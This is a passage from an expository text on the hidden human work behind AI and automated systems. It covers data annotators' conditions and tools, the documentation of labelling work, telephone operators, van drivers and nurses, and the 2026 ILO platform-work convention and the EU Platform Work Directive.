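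Of those interviewed, 55 per cent had run into trouble because live data was messier than training data, for example when dust settled on a lens or wind moved a camera. Another problem, described by 43 per cent, including some of the same people, was that developers made decisions that needed an expert in the field. Conflicting incentives between developers and the partners who collected data affected 32 per cent, and poor documentation affected 21 per cent. Some failures took two or three years to appear. Those interviewed said people gave these problems little attention because building models led to publications and jobs, while careful data work was hard to track and clients were reluctant to pay for it.

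Treating data workers better wouldn't prevent every problem behind the 92 per cent, such as a camera moving in the wind, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of neglecting them. Sambasivan and colleagues also had no comparison group of projects that had invested more in their data.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) later tested the effects of instructions and financial incentives on 307 annotators, divided into six groups. Annotators given clear rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those given vague standards. Extra money also improved accuracy, and the group with both clear rules and extra money did best, labelling 87.5 per cent of the items correctly. Clear rules improved accuracy more per dollar, so a developer who cares only about accuracy should fix the instructions before raising pay. But the experiment was too short to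 measure what a firm gains by keeping experienced annotators, who in India typically left within 18 months.

### Tools for workers on Mechanical Turk

Clients on Mechanical Turk could reject a worker's answers and refuse to pay, and the rejections counted against the worker's record. Workers had no official way to rate clients. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman describe the browser add-on they built to let them do so. Workers scored clients on how well they communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they judged the work. The scores appeared next to the client's name in the list of tasks, so other workers could check them before accepting a job.

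Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested whether these ratings were useful. They found that workers earned 40 per cent higher effective pay from well-rated clients, because the tasks took less time and the clients rejected less work. In a separate experiment, a good reputation let a client recruit workers faster, with no loss of quality.

An individual worker could therefore earn more by checking the ratings, but workers as a group gain only if badly rated clients improve or lose business to better ones. Otherwise, other workers end up with the bad tasks. Writing reviews is also unpaid work. The system requires workers to know who the client is, so it would be little use to a Mercor contractor whose managers refer only to "the client".

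Ratings help workers avoid a client but not negotiate with one. In *We Are Dynamo*, Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015) describe Dynamo, a website they built to help workers negotiate. Workers could use it to propose campaigns, vote on them and organise anonymously. They first had to prove that they worked on Mechanical Turk by completing a small task there to receive a code. Their campaigns produced guidelines for academic clients that covered fair pay, as well as letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive.

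The researchers found that campaigns tended to lose momentum or break down in quarrels. Somebody had to keep each one moving, for instance by setting a deadline for a debate, and a website doesn't remove the need for this articulation work. Dynamo also depended on Amazon, the company it was meant to influence. Amazon later closed the account the researchers used for the entry task, so new workers couldn't join.

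Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019) designed *Fair Work* for clients who underpay because they misjudge how long a task takes. The client adds one line of code to the task page. Workers then report how long they spent, and the program combines their answers and pays a bonus if the price works out below a minimum hourly wage. Suppose the minimum is $15 an hour and a client pays 50 cents for a task that should take two minutes. If workers typically report four minutes, they are earning $7.50 an hour, so the program pays each another 50 cents. In tests, workers' reports came close to the times the researchers observed, and the program set pay more accurately than clients did.

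A client who underpays on purpose won't install the program. The program also covers only time spent on tasks, so the hours workers spend searching for them stay unpaid.

All three tools lost their market when Mechanical Turk closed in September 2026. Their ideas could work elsewhere, but ratings would help an employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi much less, because she can't choose between clients or tasks.

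### Recording who labelled the data

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard list of questions, including who collected the data and how much they earned. *CrowdWorkSheets* has more detailed questions about labelling, including how the developer worded the task, why it chose these annotators and how it dealt with disagreement. Later users could have learned from such a record that the face-labelling job in Sofia offered only seven ethnicities.

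In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) tested whether engineers use such records. She gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet for it. While thinking aloud, those 11 mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and took place outside the engineers' normal jobs. At work, they might have less time to read a datasheet and face more pressure to ignore it.

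A datasheet can help only if somebody fills it in. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers describe their annotators' work. They examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main conferences and journals in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language.

| Share of tasks for which the paper gave | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
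|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators received any pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Any training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| The total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| The number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Reporting has improved, but about two-thirds of recent tasks are still described without a pay figure. In 2022 the field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial jump in reporting that year, and the improvement slowed afterwards. They suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. Researchers also reported less when people judged a model's output than when people built a dataset, although such judgements often support a paper's main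 claim that its model is better.

A language model extracted all this information from the papers. On 72 tasks that people had also coded and discussed, it matched their agreed answer 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. For guidelines the figure was 72 per cent, so that row of the table is less certain. The sample may also make the field look better than it is, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract. They caution that annotators may have been paid properly even if a paper doesn't mention pay.

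A datasheet that gave only the hourly rate in OpenAI's contracts with Sama would be specific and accurate but could still mislead, because the workers were paid far less. It would need to record both what the client paid and what the workers received.

### Keeping the dissenting votes

A majority vote discards the difference between a unanimous judgement and a narrow one. The simplest remedy is to store every vote and train the model on the proportions, known as soft labels. Suppose three annotators out of five call a dent "severe". If the model gives "severe" a probability of q, a common training penalty is

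penalty = −[0.6 × log(q) + 0.4 × log(1 − q)]

This penalty is lowest when q is 0.6, so training pushes the model's prediction to match the split among the annotators. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the penalty becomes −log(q), which keeps falling until q reaches 1, so training pushes the model toward full confidence about a dent on which the annotators disagreed.

Proportions can still hide who disagreed. Suppose 80 annotators from one community and 20 from another read the same comment, and 8 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one find it insulting. The majority label is "not insulting" and the soft label is 0.26, almost the same as if a quarter of each group had found it insulting. To preserve the difference, the developer has to record which group each vote came from.

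*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) presents a model that predicts each annotator's label separately, while sharing what it learns about the text across all of them. On seven tasks, it performed as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels, so keeping the disagreement didn't reduce accuracy.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets developers choose whose predicted votes determine a model's output. Someone building a filter for abusive comments might specify a jury in which half the members are women, and the model predicts how that jury would vote. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed. This approach makes the choice of jury visible, so others can challenge it, but the developer still makes it. The votes are also only predictions of how real people would vote, and they are likely to be less accurate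 for groups with few annotators in the data.

These methods require developers to hold more personal information about annotators, who may not want a client to know their religion or politics. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, which developers would rather remove than reproduce. Few researchers have adopted even the simplest method, soft labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found them in only 14 tasks over the eight years, compared with 336 that used a majority vote.

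### Annotators who help write the categories

All these methods record how people vote on categories that somebody else has chosen. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to help write the categories as well. The team was building a dataset of news stories about feminicide (the killing of women because of their gender) and other gender-related violence. They hoped it might lead to a tool for identifying harmful reporting, such as stories that blame the victim. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, mostly activists, journalists and researchers.

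Fifty of them came to an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In small groups, they each labelled one to three articles using a draft list of good and bad practices, then discussed what the list had missed. They proposed a category for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility, and the researchers extended the task to include photographs. Translation caused a problem when the draft's example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants couldn't agree on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime.

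Gao and colleagues therefore held separate workshops for 31 Spanish speakers and 14 English speakers. The Spanish speakers were mostly from Latin America and had enough in common to agree on a working list. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it harder to agree. The researchers call the goal "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose that isn't meant to settle the matter everywhere.

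Afterwards, 28 people annotated an average of 15.5 articles each at home. They could ask questions in a group chat and a weekly video call. Unlike the annotators in Sofia, they could still change the categories at this stage.

The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Those who annotated at home received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did at least five articles. At these rates, the payments totalled between $3,800 and $9,800 for about 434 completed annotations. This excludes the researchers' time, which was probably the larger cost. Splitting the workshops by language doubled the organising work, and some payments abroad arrived late because the universities had no good system for making them.

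In a feedback survey, participants gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 for how much they had learned that was relevant to their own work. Gao and colleagues don't compare a model trained on these labels with one trained on ordinary crowd workers' labels, so the project shows that annotators can improve the categories, but not how much a finished system benefits. The participants also shared a political commitment, which made agreement easier. One participant thought discussing news coverage together might be useful enough to make the AI tool unnecessary.

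In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers choose the research questions too. Nineteen data workers, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, have studied their own workplaces with their colleagues. They publish the results in formats they choose, such as reports, films and comics. Alexis Chávez investigated how Mechanical Turk made some workers more dependent on the company by paying them in Amazon gift cards instead of money. A survey about hourly pay could easily miss this problem. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former content moderator and a clinical psychologist, designed a mental-health programme for data workers.

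Several of the inquiries are about organising, and workers who volunteer to investigate their employer are unlikely to be typical. Their inquiries are therefore more useful for discovering problems than for estimating how common those problems are. The project's overview doesn't report what the project cost or whether any employer has changed its practices as a result.

### What companies have adopted

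*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who develop AI at companies. In the earlier studies, documentation was often missing or depended on one motivated employee. More recent studies describe companies using datasheets and similar records, and some companies include documentation in employees' performance targets. Staff still worry that documentation can become a box-ticking exercise, and they struggle to keep records up to date when models change quickly.

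The evidence on annotators is much thinner. Deng and colleagues cite only five studies of how companies work with outside annotators. They report that some teams have tried changing pay structures, providing mental-health resources and improving communication between engineers and annotators. But they cite the same two studies for these changes as for the earlier, more negative picture, so this is weak evidence that conditions have improved.

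Problems that annotators notice still rarely reach the people who could fix them. Annotators have few ways to object to an instruction that might build in bias, and the vendor often stands between them and the developer. Deng and colleagues suggest protected channels for raising concerns. These would have helped the annotator in India who had a sound engineering argument about dry grass but couldn't raise it with anyone at the client. But someone at the developer would need time to read and answer the messages, and more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other AI development ahead of this kind of work.

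### Tools and bargaining power

None of these tools reduces the number of people competing for a task. If a client offers 20 cents and enough people accept, neither a bad rating nor a thorough datasheet forces the client to offer 30. The tools might even help a bad market last by making it more tolerable.

The people who built the tools have answers to this. Whiting and colleagues wanted to make decent pay easy for clients who were already willing to offer it, a modest goal that still helps the workers those clients hire. Salehi and colleagues tried to change the balance of power by helping workers act together. In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016), Irani and Silberman criticised admirers who portrayed them as brilliant designers and the workers as helpless. Their rating tool, Turkopticon, helped to bring together people who could then make demands, and it later became an organisation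 that campaigned for workers, with Krystal Kauffman, a Mechanical Turk worker, as its lead organiser. Amazon could still close Mechanical Turk, though.

Participation doesn't necessarily give people control over their pay either. Gao and colleagues considered asking participants how to pay for the annotation done at home, but decided the question would burden them, since the universities' budgets and payment rules left them little influence over the answer. The researchers set the rates themselves. Most participants who commented were pleased, but the researchers had still made the decision as an employer would, though with more care than usual.

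A developer can write better terms for annotators into its contract with the vendor. It could pay for checkers, for time spent asking questions, and for redoing a batch when its own instructions were unclear. At the Indian firms, annotators bore part of the cost of redoing such batches. These terms would raise the price of each label, so a vendor that offered them on its own would risk losing the contract to a cheaper rival.

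## Designing deployed systems around mediation and repair

A company that overlooks the people working around its software can end up with a worse product. US West learned this in the 1990s when it tried to automate part of directory assistance, the service that people called to ask for a telephone number.

### What the telephone operators were doing

Directory assistance looks easy to automate. Designers pictured a "canonical call", in which a caller names a town and a person or business, the operator finds the listing, and a recorded voice reads out the number. If every call went like this, a machine could ask for the town and name, and the operator would only have to search. The average call took less than half a minute, but US West handled so many that saving a tenth of a second on each added up to a significant sum.

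Callers often didn't know the name to ask for. *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers* (Muller, Carr and colleagues, 1995) describes an operator who made sense of a request for "Vialsystics" by asking whether the caller meant birth records, which come under vital statistics. Another operator asked a caller "was it a moving violation?" because the answer determined which court to look up. A machine that recorded only a town and a name would have passed on "Vialsystics" without the conversation that clarified it.

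Other researchers had missed this work because they used formal models that divide a job into timed steps. The models had worked very well for toll operators, who place calls and arrange billing. But when researchers used similar models to predict how new technology would affect directory assistance, the predictions were far off. Nardi reports that Muller complained that these methods don't show when they have missed part of a job.

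Muller and his colleagues used a method called CARD (Collaborative Analysis of Requirements and Design). Muller (2003), in *Collecting and Validating Stories from and with End-Users*, explains that each card is about the size of a playing card and represents one part of the job. It may show a screen, a conversation, or something in the worker's head, such as a goal, a strategy or a surprise. A team lays the cards out in order, like a storyboard, and adds or alters cards where the story doesn't fit. Because the deck includes thoughts, it can show steps that a flow chart of screens would leave out, such as "work out which court the caller needs".

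At US West, training department staff laid out the cards with a human factors specialist, then checked the result with the operators' union, the Communications Workers of America. No operators took part at this stage. Ten operators selected by the union then each let the researchers videotape an hour of live calls. Afterward, they watched their own tapes and explained what they had been doing.

The researchers analysed 50 calls from each operator and found that 53 per cent required some kind of expertise, or "knowledge work", and 31 per cent required more than one kind. More than half the callers volunteered information beyond the town and the name. At a second office 700 miles away, a researcher scored 410 calls while listening live and found knowledge work in 41 per cent. Without a tape to replay, the researcher probably missed some of the subtler cases.

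These percentages depend on what counts as knowledge work, and the researchers who defined the categories were arguing that operators were experts. But even at half the rate they found, one call in four or five would involve knowledge work, which is too many for a designer to treat as exceptions.

The earlier models may have been right about routine calls. Muller and colleagues also observed one toll operator for a morning. The operator needed expertise in 38 per cent of all 128 calls, but in only 17 per cent of those that just needed connecting and billing. The modellers had probably studied simpler calls like these. In *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, Muller (1999) concluded that whether work is invisible depends on who is looking at it, not on the work itself.

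The team's research informed the second prototype, which divided the conversation differently between machine and operator. Both operators and customers liked it better than the first. It also saved time on each enquiry, though perhaps only a fraction of a second.

### Questions to ask before launch

The designers of the first prototype gave a machine part of a conversation without knowing what the operator did in it. Similar oversights caused trouble at Duke's hospital, in Shucle's vans, in Rajasthan and at the airport with the cleaning robots. They suggest four questions:

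- Who will explain the system's decisions? At Duke, the nurses did, by reading patients' charts before they phoned the doctors. The design team hadn't planned for this.
- What will that person know, and what may they change? Shucle's drivers could see a new route but not the reason for it, and had no clear permission to depart from it.
- Who answers for the result? In Rajasthan, some supervisors held back from answering the chatbot's questions because they feared blame for a wrong answer.
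- Has anyone budgeted the time? Airport cleaners had to leave their rounds to attend to a robot, and nobody had made the rounds shorter.

Suppose a shared van is due at a railway station at 9.00, and one passenger has a train at 9.10. The software adds a pickup, which moves the arrival to 9.06. The passenger asks the driver what is going on.

If the service works like Shucle, the driver has to explain the extra stop to the passenger, because nobody else is there to do it. The screen shows the stop but not why this van has to make it. The driver could save two minutes by letting the passenger out on the near side of the station, but the log would show a missed stop. If the passenger misses the train, the driver gets the bad rating. The timetable allows time for driving and boarding but not for calming anyone down.

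Sohn and colleagues want companies to reconsider who explains such decisions, who has discretion and who is accountable. They didn't test specific remedies, so any argument for or against one has to rest on what the drivers told them.

### Four ways to handle the detour

The simplest change is to tell the driver the reason for a detour. The screen might read, "Extra pickup, adds 6 minutes. The next van would take 20." The driver would no longer have to guess the reason or call a route "efficient" without being able to check. But an employer that supplies an explanation can also require drivers to recite it, and treat a complaint as proof that they recited it badly. Reading the message also takes drivers' eyes off the road, so it should be short and appear while the van is stopped.

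The company could instead tell the passenger directly, through the app. The explanation then comes from the company, which made the decision, and the driver is spared an argument. A passenger who learns before boarding that the trip may take up to ten minutes longer can also choose a taxi. The wording matters, because "Your driver is running late" makes the delay look like the fault of the driver, who had no say in it, whereas "We have added a stop" makes clear that the service caused it. The company may also decide that informed passengers have no reason to be annoyed, and blame the driver if they are. Some passengers won't read the message and will ask the driver anyway.

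Permitting small deviations would legitimize some of what drivers already do. A rule might let them drop a passenger anywhere safe within 100 metres of the official stop, but never speed or skip another passenger's stop. The driver could then use the near side of the station without risking a reprimand.

The shortcut may become compulsory. Suppose drivers regularly save two minutes on a 20-minute route this way. If the software estimates journey times from its own records, it will begin to allow only 18 minutes, and a driver who goes to the official stop will be two minutes late. Annotators in India saw their daily targets rise in much the same way. The company could prevent the timetable from tightening by calculating it from the official route only. Passengers may also start to demand the favour, and the driver then has to refuse in person when the place isn't safe.

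The driver could also record why a deviation happened by pressing "passenger request" or "stop blocked" at the end of the trip. This would protect drivers who would otherwise look disobedient in the log. It would also help the company improve the service. For example, a hundred requests to use the near side of the station would suggest that the official stop is in the wrong place.

But a log of reasons also shows how many deviations each driver records. If one driver records 30 in a month and another records 10, the first may have a harder route or be more honest. If a manager ranks them by the count, drivers will soon learn to stop recording deviations. Sohn and colleagues warn against turning mediation into more metrics or surveillance for drivers.

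Removing the names would fix this, but a driver accused of ignoring the route would then have no entry to point to. One option is to send the company only the totals for each stop and let each driver keep a personal copy of their entries, which they can choose to produce in a dispute.

None of these changes deals with the rating. As long as the passenger gives one score for the whole trip, the driver has a strong reason to make up for delays the company causes. The app could ask about the route and the driver separately, although an angry passenger may mark both down. It would be safer for the company to evaluate drivers without counting any trip on which the software added a long detour.

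### Why visible work can become easier to control

Each of these remedies carries a risk for the driver, which is greatest where the company gains a new record. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied offices and their technology, explained why in a 1995 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *Making work visible*, that compares accounts of work to maps. A mapmaker has a purpose and leaves out whatever doesn't serve it. A person who describes someone else's job does the same, and those choices can look like facts to anyone who sees only the finished description. Suchman therefore saw being able to describe one's own work as a form of power.

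She gives the example of a law firm where the lawyers had a naive idea of a task that paralegals did for them. The lawyers were too far removed from the task to notice that it took complex interpretation. Even video doesn't settle such matters, because viewers who know the technology but not the job may think a worker is misusing a machine when the worker is doing something sensible.

Suchman also describes how a tool for coordinating work can become a tool for controlling it. An airline's ground staff recorded the movements of planes to coordinate with one another, but management could use the same records to evaluate the staff. The staff needed some slack between the schedule and what it takes to get a plane off the ground, and a more exact tracking system could remove that slack. Management could likewise use records from the van driver's "stop blocked" button to evaluate the driver.

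Workers' own accounts aren't neutral either. *Making work visible* (Suchman, 2016), a later book chapter with the same title, treats every representation of work as an interpretation, including workers' own. A driver might leave out the speeding, for example. That omission matters to passengers and other road users, so someone else still needs to check the records workers write.

Star and Strauss saw that making work visible can bring both recognition and surveillance. As Nardi recounts, they worried that technologies such as smart badges and "affective computing", which deals with people's emotions, might let employers measure even the most creative and best-paid work. They also mentioned that doctors were increasingly worried about health insurers' control over their practice.

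Some work depends on not being recorded. Libby Bishop studied the informal side of employment in a paper for Nardi's special issue, and Nardi concludes from it that people sometimes need the freedom not to be accountable. They use small deceptions to spare feelings, rearrange a day or slip away when they have to. The shop manager who told people "your card didn't go through" could hardly have logged "pretended not to suspect theft" where customers might later ask to see it. If he had to record every such encounter, he might stop being tactful and accuse people.

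Making work visible can also lead others to take it over. Diana Forsythe wrote about ethnographers, who had persuaded companies that watching people work was valuable. Some companies then concluded that anybody could do it, and trainers offered three-day courses. One doctor suggested putting Forsythe's interview transcripts on the web, as if they were raw material she had merely collected.

### The nurses' classification

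The Nursing Interventions Classification, which the Iowa group developed, shows how people doing invisible work can try to gain recognition without also being controlled. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, starts from the point that nurses had a good deal to gain from recognition. Hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, so their accounts did not show nurses' work separately. As hospitals based more decisions on computer records, work missing from those records was at a disadvantage because nobody could evaluate or reward it.

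The original system listed 336 interventions in 26 classes. They included delivering painkillers into the space around the spinal cord and "cough enhancement", which covered activities that help a patient breathe. Each entry had a definition and a list of activities, so researchers could compare nursing across hospitals and study its results.

The same list could help a manager break up the job. Suppose a nurse spends 15 minutes helping a patient wash. Once washing is a separate item with a cost attached, a manager may give it to a lower-paid assistant. This could be a reasonable saving, but the nurse may also have noticed during the wash that the patient was confused or had a new rash. If the record shows only "washing", the manager won't know that the hospital has also lost an examination.

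The Iowa team anticipated this and deliberately left parts of the classification vague. It named each intervention but didn't specify every activity within it. A hospital could therefore see that a nurse had done "cough enhancement" without getting a minute-by-minute list to compare with a target. Designers of other systems can do the same. For a van driver, "helped a passenger with a route change" may be enough to justify extra time without a record of the conversation.

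The project still had drawbacks for nurses. At one test site, they said that using the classification and its new computer system was like going to a different foreign country every day and turned them from experts into novices. The team also suspected that some nurses picked whatever the screen offered instead of searching for the right term, which would make the records less accurate. The theorist William Cody objected that the project standardised the language of nursing around a single school of thought.

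The classification also had to satisfy people outside nursing. One researcher wanted to include "culture brokerage", but first had to get it into the research literature as something nurses did. Until then, a nurse who had done this work for years would have had no suitable entry for it. Bowker and colleagues point out that such gaps are hard to prove later, because the records contain only what the classification includes.

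They don't report whether hospitals actually used the system to reassign nurses' work, and they call the downsides of visibility "as yet uncertain". They describe plausible dangers but don't measure them. Staying invisible has drawbacks too. When hospitals introduce new digital technology, they usually give nurses extra organising tasks. *Making the invisible visible*, a study by Olive, Gastaldi and Radaelli of nurses who coordinate telemedicine, reports that those tasks don't always lead to a better role, especially if others don't see the work.

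### Whether better tools only make people work harder

Qin and Cheon raise the more basic objection that efficient tools can become "instruments of intensified extraction", even if their designers only wanted to help. Their argument draws on labour process theory, which studies how employers get as much useful effort as possible from the working time they buy. Employers can lengthen the working day or make each hour more intense.

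Suppose a telephone operator spends seven hours a day on calls that average 25 seconds, which comes to 1,008 calls. A better design cuts the average to 24 seconds. The company can now have her handle 1,050 calls for the same wage, keep her at 1,008 and give her almost 17 minutes more rest, or handle the same total number of calls with 4 per cent fewer operators. Whoever controls staffing and pace chooses among these outcomes.

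Andrew Friedman, one of the writers Qin and Cheon discuss, distinguished direct control, in which managers supervise workers closely, from "responsible autonomy", in which they give workers some leeway so that the firm can benefit from their adaptability. Permission to deviate from the route, such as letting the driver choose where to stop at the station, fits responsible autonomy. The driver gains a little freedom and the company may avoid a complaint from the passenger, but the company still decides how many detours to allow.

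Workers' approval of a system doesn't prove that it serves their interests. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers treated beating their production quotas as a game. They enjoyed it, and by playing it they also consented to the system that profited from their extra effort. His analysis suggests that the operators' acceptance of the second prototype is weak evidence that it was good for them.

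This argument has some merit, but it can make the theory hard to test. If workers' dislike of a tool is evidence of coercion and their liking for it is evidence of manufactured consent, no reaction would count against the theory. A more useful test is what happened afterwards to pace, staffing, pay and workers' power to change the rules. Nardi doesn't report any of these for the operators. Qin and Cheon also acknowledge that critics accused Harry Braverman, who revived the theory in the 1970s, of portraying workers as too passive. The nurses' example supports that criticism, since they actively kept their classification vague.

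The most modest answer designers can give to the objection is that a driver who has a true explanation is better off today than one who has to invent an explanation, whoever owns the vans. That is reason enough to provide one, though it does not change the number of detours.

Another answer is to involve workers in design. Muller's *Participatory Design* traces this practice to Scandinavia, where university researchers formed alliances with trade unions in a movement for democracy at work. The practice later became a commercial tool, and critics have called some American versions too friendly to management. A company can invite workers to a workshop, learn what they know and still make every important decision without them. The US West study falls somewhere between the Scandinavian alliances and these management-friendly versions. The union selected the operators, checked the findings and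 was also working with the company to describe other jobs as knowledge work, but it was management that acted on the results.

Designers can also refuse to build certain kinds of surveillance. A manager can't discipline drivers using a record the system never made. This protection lasts only until someone orders a new version, so drivers would be safer with an agreement that the company can't add individual tracking or use the reasons for deviations to evaluate them without the drivers' consent.

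Qin and Cheon's theory suggests going further and reuniting planning and execution. Drivers would then help decide how long a detour the software may impose, instead of only dealing with the consequences. They might set a limit of four minutes when someone on board has a train to catch. Passengers waiting for a van would then wait longer, so they would need a say too. A designer who works for the company can propose this arrangement but usually lacks the authority to adopt it.

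### Where visibility has helped

The cases in which visibility worked out well share some features, but most of the accounts come from researchers who took part in the projects, and there is no matching collection of failures to compare them with.

In the better cases, workers or their representatives had some control over the description of their work. US West's researchers had ten hours of video of operators at work, which a manager could have searched for slow or impolite calls. It helped that the union chose the participants and that the operators explained the tapes themselves. Muller argues for this kind of checking because anyone who speaks for users is "partial" in two senses, leaving things out and having a stake in the result. He also describes a New Zealand project in which Noble and Robinson had design students and a union of low-status service workers produce photographs of the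 workers' jobs. The two groups argued productively about what the pictures meant.

The findings also led to changes in how work was arranged, rather than in the workers. At US West, they changed which parts of the conversation the machine and the operator handled. When Yrjö Engeström and his colleagues helped to reorganise a children's hospital in Finland, they used simple diagrams to start discussions with the people whose work would change. In an office redesign that Bishop took part in, the employees could decide how high the partitions should be and whether people should have their own desks. They gave up some of their floor space so that a new colleague could have a permanent place, because they wanted to protect the informal talk that kept the team together. A manager working only from a floor plan might well have removed the desks to save space.

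Duke's hospital created a full-time post to support the frontline staff, which paid for some of the work the hospital had discovered. Recognizing such work without providing time or money for it can leave people with the same work and the added task of documenting it.

Some workers need their work to be visible to get any help with it. Kristina Westerberg studied women who managed home care in Sweden and found that they formed networks as needed to advise one another on problems that fell outside the official hierarchy. The managers welcomed a planned computer system that would handle their forms and statistics, but nobody discussed whether it could also help them consult one another. The designers didn't know about the networks, so they could hardly support them. If the managers had told them, a private messaging tool might have been enough, with no record for their superiors of who had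 asked whom for help.

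## What labour and data law now require

A company's promise not to track drivers individually protects only its own drivers, but a law can set the same rule for a whole industry. Some recent laws cover people who label data or rate chatbots' answers, mainly by regulating platforms, so a worker's rights may depend on whether her employer counts as a platform.

### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* (2026).

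The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can be online or in a particular place, and the worker can be employed or self-employed. The definition therefore covers ranking chatbot answers at home for Outlier as well as delivering food. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the activities the treaty addresses. A country may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers that raise substantial special problems, but it must first consult unions and employers, and later report its reasons.

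The rules on pay are weaker for the self-employed. Every worker must be paid in full and on time, with clear information about any deductions, but only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage and compensation for expenses. For everyone else, a country only has to "give consideration" to a minimum. Countries must also make sure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work, so a contractor who is really an employee could gain the right to the minimum wage.

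The treaty defines pay as the amount due for "the work performed" and doesn't mention time spent looking for tasks or taking unpaid tests. Unless national law counts that time as work, a platform could comply even if a rater's effective pay is well below the advertised rate.

Before hiring someone, a platform must tell them about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or make decisions about it, and how far those systems affect working conditions. A worker can later ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms her working arrangements or her access to work. She can also ask for a review if the decision withholds money she is owed, suspends her account or ends her engagement. Countries must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews.

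Suppose a program flags a rater for using AI to do her tasks, closes her account and withholds $300. To give her a meaningful answer, the platform needs a record of what triggered the decision and the evidence for it, as well as an employee with the authority to reverse it. The employee can't review the decision if the only record is "closed: quality".

That employee's time is part of the cost of running the system. If a platform with 100,000 workers suspends 2 per cent of them each month and half ask for a review, it has 1,000 cases a month. If each case takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. One person can finish them in a week by spending two minutes on each, but she will do little more than approve the automated suspensions. The treaty doesn't specify how much time or authority a reviewer needs.

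It also requires countries to act against work-related illness, and lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. This right is more useful to a courier in a storm than to a content moderator, whose illness may develop over months. The general duty to assess and prevent risks would probably help the moderator more.

The treaty adopted by the conference binds only the countries that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so even if two had done so on the day it was adopted, it would not have applied anywhere before June 2027.

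### The European Union's directive

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) required EU countries to bring their national laws into line by 2 December 2026. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a worker in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company.

Its best-known rule is a presumption of employment. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law determines which facts count. A rater whose platform sets a time limit for each task and monitors her screen seems to have a stronger case than a translator who sets her own prices and deadlines.

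The directive's limits on algorithmic management also protect self-employed workers. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work, or to predict whether they will join a union. It may not identify a worker by searching for their face in a database of many people. If data-protection law otherwise allows it, the platform may still compare a worker's selfie with an earlier photograph of the same worker, as Uber did with the driver who had shaved off his beard.

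The directive is stricter than the ILO treaty on account closures because it requires a human to make the initial decision. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately. When Mercor relaunched its Instagram-tagging project at lower pay, workers could no longer message one another directly. A platform covered by the directive would have to provide another channel.

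### Workers these rules may not reach

Sama's annotators in Nairobi have employment contracts, so a presumption of employment would give them nothing new. They might benefit from the rules on automated decisions, but only if Sama counts as a platform or as an intermediary between a platform and its workers. A firm might meet the ILO's definition of a platform if its software assigns tasks to staff, but might not if team leaders assign them. A contractor that supplies people to an AI developer's own task platform looks more like an intermediary. If the contracting chain includes no platform, the annotators have to rely on their country's ordinary labour law. GIZ describes data workers as concentrated in the Global South, where such safeguards are often weak.

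The directive applies to platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If one person in Lyon and another in Nairobi rate answers on the same project, it covers only the one in Lyon. Under the ILO treaty, each country applies the rules to platforms that operate in its territory and people who work there, so protection for the rater in Nairobi depends mainly on Kenya ratifying it. The treaty also provides that the law of the place where the work is done should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, which leaves room for exceptions.

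| Worker | ILO treaty | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance rater in Lyon | If France ratifies | Yes, through French law |
| Freelance rater in Nairobi | If Kenya ratifies | No |
| Outsourcing firm's employee in Sofia | If Bulgaria ratifies and a platform is involved | If a platform is involved |
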